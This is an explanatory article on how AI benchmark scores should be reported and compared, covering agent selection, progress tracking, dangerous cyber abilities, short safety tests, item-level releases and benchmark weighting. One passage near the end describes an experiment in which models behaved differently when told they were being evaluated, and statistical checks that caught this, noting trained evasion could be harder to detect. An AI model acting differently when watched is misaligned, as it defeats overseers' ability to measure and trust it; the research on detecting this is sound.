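Other sources give some evidence about real work, but they don't test whether the scores predict it. Hong found that neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, so a model can be at the top of an ability scale and still fall short of what an employer needs. However, these two models have almost the same score, so comparing them can't show whether higher scores go with better work. Records of accepted pull requests cover more agents and include real decisions by maintainers, but the agents did different mixes of work.

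Vague instructions at work, like the shortened prompts that lowered GPT-5's performance on GDPval, might reduce every agent's success rate without changing their ranking. A buyer could then still use the scores to choose an agent, but not to plan staff hours, because that requires knowing the actual success rate.

### A common test for the competing scores

To compare the average, a single ability and a profile fairly, researchers would need to use all three to predict the same future tasks:

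1. Choose about twenty current agents, fix their models, scaffolds and settings, and run them all on the same set of existing benchmarks.
2. Collect new tasks from real workplaces and run a few older agents on a small sample of them, so that every forecaster has the same information about their difficulty.
3. Publish forecasts from a reweighted average, a single ability and a profile before running the chosen agents on the remaining tasks.
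4. Run every agent on every remaining task, and have people who would use the work grade it without knowing which agent produced it.

Step 2 matters because a single ability score can predict how agents will rank on new tasks, but predicting their success rates also requires knowing how hard the tasks are. The forecasters should also include a baseline that assigns every agent the same success rate, taken from the small sample.

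If the single ability predicted results as well as the profile, the extra scales would not be worth adding for that kind of work. A profile could still be useful if it did better on pairs of agents with similar totals, since buyers find those hardest to tell apart. If none of the three beat the baseline, critics of the single number and critics of the profile would both be right about that work.

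The test would need many different tasks, not just many items. Suppose the profile's average error is one point smaller than the single ability's, but the difference varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 25 independent tasks, the standard error of the difference is one point, so the result could easily be due to chance. With 100, the standard error is half a point, only just small enough to detect a one-point advantage.

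## How to report results when the items will change

Until someone runs such a comparison, buyers and regulators have to work with the scores they have, and the right report depends on what they need to decide. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of governments, advises evaluators to settle a test's purpose first, because it affects the choice of benchmark, the scoring and the report. A company choosing an agent for known work needs a forecast of how well it will do on the company's own mix of tasks. Someone tracking progress over years needs results that stay comparable as tests change. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack needs a result for that ability alone.

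### Choosing an agent for known work

A company should test agents on its own tasks if it can afford to. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, describes a four-stage method for building such a test from an organisation's objectives. Otherwise, the company can reweight published results, provided the report breaks them down by category.

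Suppose agents A and B each took a test of 350 coding items and 150 office items, with one attempt per item and the same scaffold. A report with only the averages would put A at 68% and B at 60%. The table adds the category results, 95% intervals, and the totals for a buyer who expects 40% to 70% of the work to be coding.

| | Agent A | Agent B | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 350 items | 80% ± 4 | 60% ± 5 | 20 ± 7 |
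| Office work, 150 items | 40% ± 8 | 60% ± 8 | −20 ± 11 |
| Total with 70% coding | 68% | 60% | 8 ± 6 |
| Total with 40% coding | 56% | 60% | −4 ± 7 |

If A leads by $L_c$ points in coding and B leads by $L_o$ points in office work, the two agents tie when the share of coding is

$$w^* = \frac{L_o}{L_c + L_o}.$$

Here that weight is 20/40, or 50%, but this is an estimate. Given the intervals in the table, A's lead is statistically significant only if coding makes up more than about 65% of the work, and B's only if coding makes up less than about 30%. A buyer whose share of coding falls between those limits could reasonably choose by price or by which kind of failure would do more damage.

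With more than two categories there is no single crossing point, but an evaluator can still report the largest and smallest lead across all plausible mixes. The evaluator should decide which mixes are plausible before seeing the results, since it would otherwise be easy to choose a range that favours a particular agent. If the test has no items for some part of the buyer's work, the report should leave the result for that part blank.

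The intervals in the table treat the two agents' results as unrelated. Because both agents took the same items, the evaluator could calculate more accurate intervals for the leads from the items that only one agent solved. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends an interval for almost every result and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%. A rival with 87 might be no better, because the two intervals overlap. But a difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap, as it was for the agents that solved 430 and 415 of the same 500 items.

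A buyer also needs to know the scaffold, the number of attempts, the cost per task and how the evaluator graded the work. ISED adds the exact model version, the prompts and any conflict of interest to this list. The evaluator should grade every agent the same way, but can vary the prompts and settings to see each agent at its best. For a purchase, the prompts and settings should match what the buyer would use.

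### Tracking progress over years

A rising score can come from better models, easier items or a better scaffold. A report on progress should therefore include the test version, the number of items it shares with the previous version, and the number of old models tested on both. Refitting the scale on random subsets of benchmarks, as Anthropic did, shows part of the uncertainty, but running old models on the new items is a more direct check.

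NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation warns that common methods conflate different notions of performance, such as accuracy on the exact items in a test and expected accuracy on similar items. A claim about progress usually concerns the second, so its margin of error has to account for the choice of items.

Evaluators could also publish two series of scores, one with an unchanged scaffold and one with the best scaffold available at the time. Suppose last year's model scored 50% with the old scaffold, and this year's model scores 60% with the old scaffold and 70% with a new one. Of the 20-point gain, 10 points came from changing the model alone, and the other 10 came from the new scaffold or from how well the new model uses it.

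### Judging whether a dangerous ability is present

An average score can hide a dangerous ability because it weights each ability by how many items test it, not by how much harm it could do. Suppose 5% of the items in a cybersecurity test require a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. If the success rate on those items rises from 0% to 80% with a new model, the total score rises by only 4 points, and slightly worse results on the other items could cancel that gain without making the new ability any safer.

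Results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability, show why it matters to report different skills separately. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 was level with it on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* examined finding flaws separately from exploiting them. It found a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also separated its results, reporting continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles, and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

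Which results matter depends on the scenario. If an attack requires both finding a flaw and exploiting it, an unaided model is limited by its weaker skill. But an attacker who already has a list of unrepaired flaws needs help only with exploiting them. Anyone reporting on a model's danger should state which of these cases the report covers.

A report should also give the number of attempts, since an attacker can try again. If a model fails all 60 of 60 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 5%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

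A low score may also be due only to a poor prompt. For evaluators who want to measure the upper limit of a model's ability, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends revising prompts until refusals and misunderstandings become less common, and recording each change and its effect.

### Short tests for separate abilities

Reporting abilities separately usually takes more items, but may not take many. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed results from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They found three abilities, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Three factors explained 77% of the variance and one explained 47%, though one version of parallel analysis supported only two factors.

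A plain average would hide excessive refusal, as on WildJailbreak. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and one tests whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refused everything would therefore average 83% over those six.

For each ability, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose 25 informative items using three quarters of the models, then tested them on the remaining models. The rankings from these short tests correlated with the full results at 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random sets of the same size reached 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection helped mainly with truthfulness.

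They also checked how well the truthfulness test recovered the models' ranking on TruthfulQA, one of the eight benchmarks. The correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.60 when they spread the same number of items over a single pooled test of all eight. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01), so the refusal items in the pooled test provided very little information about truthfulness.

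A short test also has the faults of the full one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the benchmarks predict safety in use or that the same items will stay informative for future models.

Item results can also show that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In one experiment, researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout the test or only on some items. A statistical check for improbable patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones, detected at least 80% of cases where the model was told to be cautious on some items, but only 35% where it was told to be cautious throughout, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Adding a comparison with each model's own earlier ability estimate raised detection to between 94% and 97%. These models were following a prompt, and a model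 trained to evade such checks might be much harder to detect.

### Stating what the score assumes

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge". *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found many omissions in about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers. None of the agent results included an evaluation plan or a statement of limits. Some of this information may have been lost when other databases copied the results. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had published a result, so readers had nothing to check it against.

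Their website links each total to its parts through five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to a scoring rule. For example, GPT-5's score of 99.4% on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

The Evaluation Card that Jo and Wilson propose has a similar name but records the evaluator's assumptions. It has four parts, which the evaluator of agents A and B could fill in like this:

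| Part of the card | Question | Answer for agents A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of capability | What does a higher score mean? | The agent should solve more tasks like those in the test |
| Task structure | Do the tasks require different skills? | Yes, so coding and office work have separate results |
| Sources of variation | What varied and what stayed fixed? | The items varied; the scaffold, wording and number of attempts stayed fixed |
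| Robustness checks | Does another theory of capability lead to the same conclusion? | Yes, a model with one ability also reverses their order when the mix changes |

A buyer can see from the third answer that the intervals don't cover a change of scaffold or wording. A card can't improve a weak test, and Jo and Wilson don't check whether having a card helps readers make better decisions. But filling in a card takes little work compared with running an agent benchmark.

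### Releasing results item by item

A reader who disagrees with the evaluator's categories or assumptions needs the results on individual items to try others. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (April 2026) argues that evaluators should normally release every item, the test conditions, the models' responses and the scores. The paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

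One of their examples is a bAbI task meant to test simple deduction. A typical item says that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the items by which models succeeded on them, the groups largely matched the answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The models' scores therefore partly reflected a tendency to pick particular animals, which an average score would not reveal.

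On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the main differences between models seemed to correspond to kinds of reasoning more than to school subjects. A report that breaks the total score down by subject might therefore use the wrong categories. This finding is tentative because GPT-5 suggested the labels for the kinds of reasoning and the researchers then revised them.

The most serious obstacle is leakage, since developers may train on released items. The April paper argues that a public record of test items would also help developers remove them from training data and help outsiders investigate suspicious results. Such a record works better against accidental leaks than against developers who deliberately train on the items to raise their scores. The paper also suggests keeping some items secret, giving access only to registered researchers, or releasing items after a delay, but acknowledges that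 nobody yet knows how well these safeguards would work. ISED thinks evaluators may have to withhold a large share of the items, because developers can use the released ones to generate similar training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a stricter approach, in which NIST tests models on data they haven't seen.

Cost is a smaller problem for a single release, because the evaluator already has the responses and only has to convert, check and upload them. Maintaining a shared archive for years is more expensive, and records of long agent runs take up far more space than answers to exam questions. Privacy law and licences can rule out any release, even to registered researchers. Tests about weapons or cyberattacks may also contain dangerous information. ISED recommends describing how the evaluators made and checked the items in these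 tests, perhaps with a few invented examples.

A partial release would still be useful. Evaluators could publish the response matrix with a category and a difficulty estimate for each item, but not the questions or answers. Readers could then reweight the results and compare agents on the items they share, though they couldn't check the questions for bad wording.

### When developers aim at the total

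A published total also influences what developers improve. Haupt and colleagues describe this as a game in which a benchmark designer announces the weight of each item and a developer decides how much effort to spend on raising the total. Effort is a burden to the developer, who also dislikes the risk that luck in training or testing will hide an improvement. The designer wants the weights that produce the most social value after subtracting the burdens of effort and risk.

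For a single item, let $w$ be the value to society of one unit of improvement, $x$ the improvement the developer makes for each unit of weight, $s$ the variance that luck adds to the score and $r$ the developer's dislike of risk. With a weight of $v$, the developer improves by $xv$, and the designer's net gain is

$$wxv - \tfrac12 xv^2 - \tfrac12 rsv^2.$$

The three terms are the value of the improvement, the cost of effort and the cost of risk. Setting the slope to zero gives the best weight:

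$$v^* = w\,\frac{x}{x + rs}.$$

If two items each have a value of 1 and an $rs$ of 1, the one that is easier to improve ($x = 4$) should get a weight of 0.8, and the harder one ($x = 1$) should get 0.5. If the harder item is also noisier, so that its $rs$ is 4, its weight falls to 0.2. Without noise, each item's weight would equal its value, however hard it was to improve.

Buyers need different weights from developers. If office work makes up 60% of the job a buyer has for the agent, it should count for 60% of the forecast, even if developers can do little to improve the agent's performance on it. A total weighted for developers can therefore be a poor guide for buyers, which is another reason to publish the category results beside it.

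Haupt and colleagues estimated value, improvability and noise for a collection of mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They estimated value from a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to automate and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. Few benchmark items related to activities where workers welcomed AI as both a replacement and an assistant. Every mathematics item ranked below at least one general-knowledge item by the workers' preferences.

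Fine-tuning on worked examples was the cheapest way to improve performance on half of the items. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, was cheapest for 35%, and more initial training on large amounts of text was cheapest for 14%. Performance on this last group was also much more expensive to improve, so weighting all items equally could lead developers to neglect them. Benchmarks also differed in noise. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, was about three times as noisy as MMLU after adjusting for difficulty.

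These results are a demonstration more than a guide to setting weights. Workers' preferences leave out consumers, scientists and public safety, and mathematics might rank much higher if scientific discovery counted. A language model judged which work activities each item involved. The estimates of cost and noise come from two families of small models, with 4 billion and 410 million parameters, and the tests included no agent tasks. Haupt and colleagues did not calculate a final set of weights, which would require choosing how much the developer dislikes risk.

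The basic game has one developer. When two developers compete for first place, the formula has the same form, but its risk term can become negative if the prize for winning is large enough. Giving noisy items extra weight can then be justified, because they make effort less likely to decide the winner and so discourage both developers from putting too much effort into competing.
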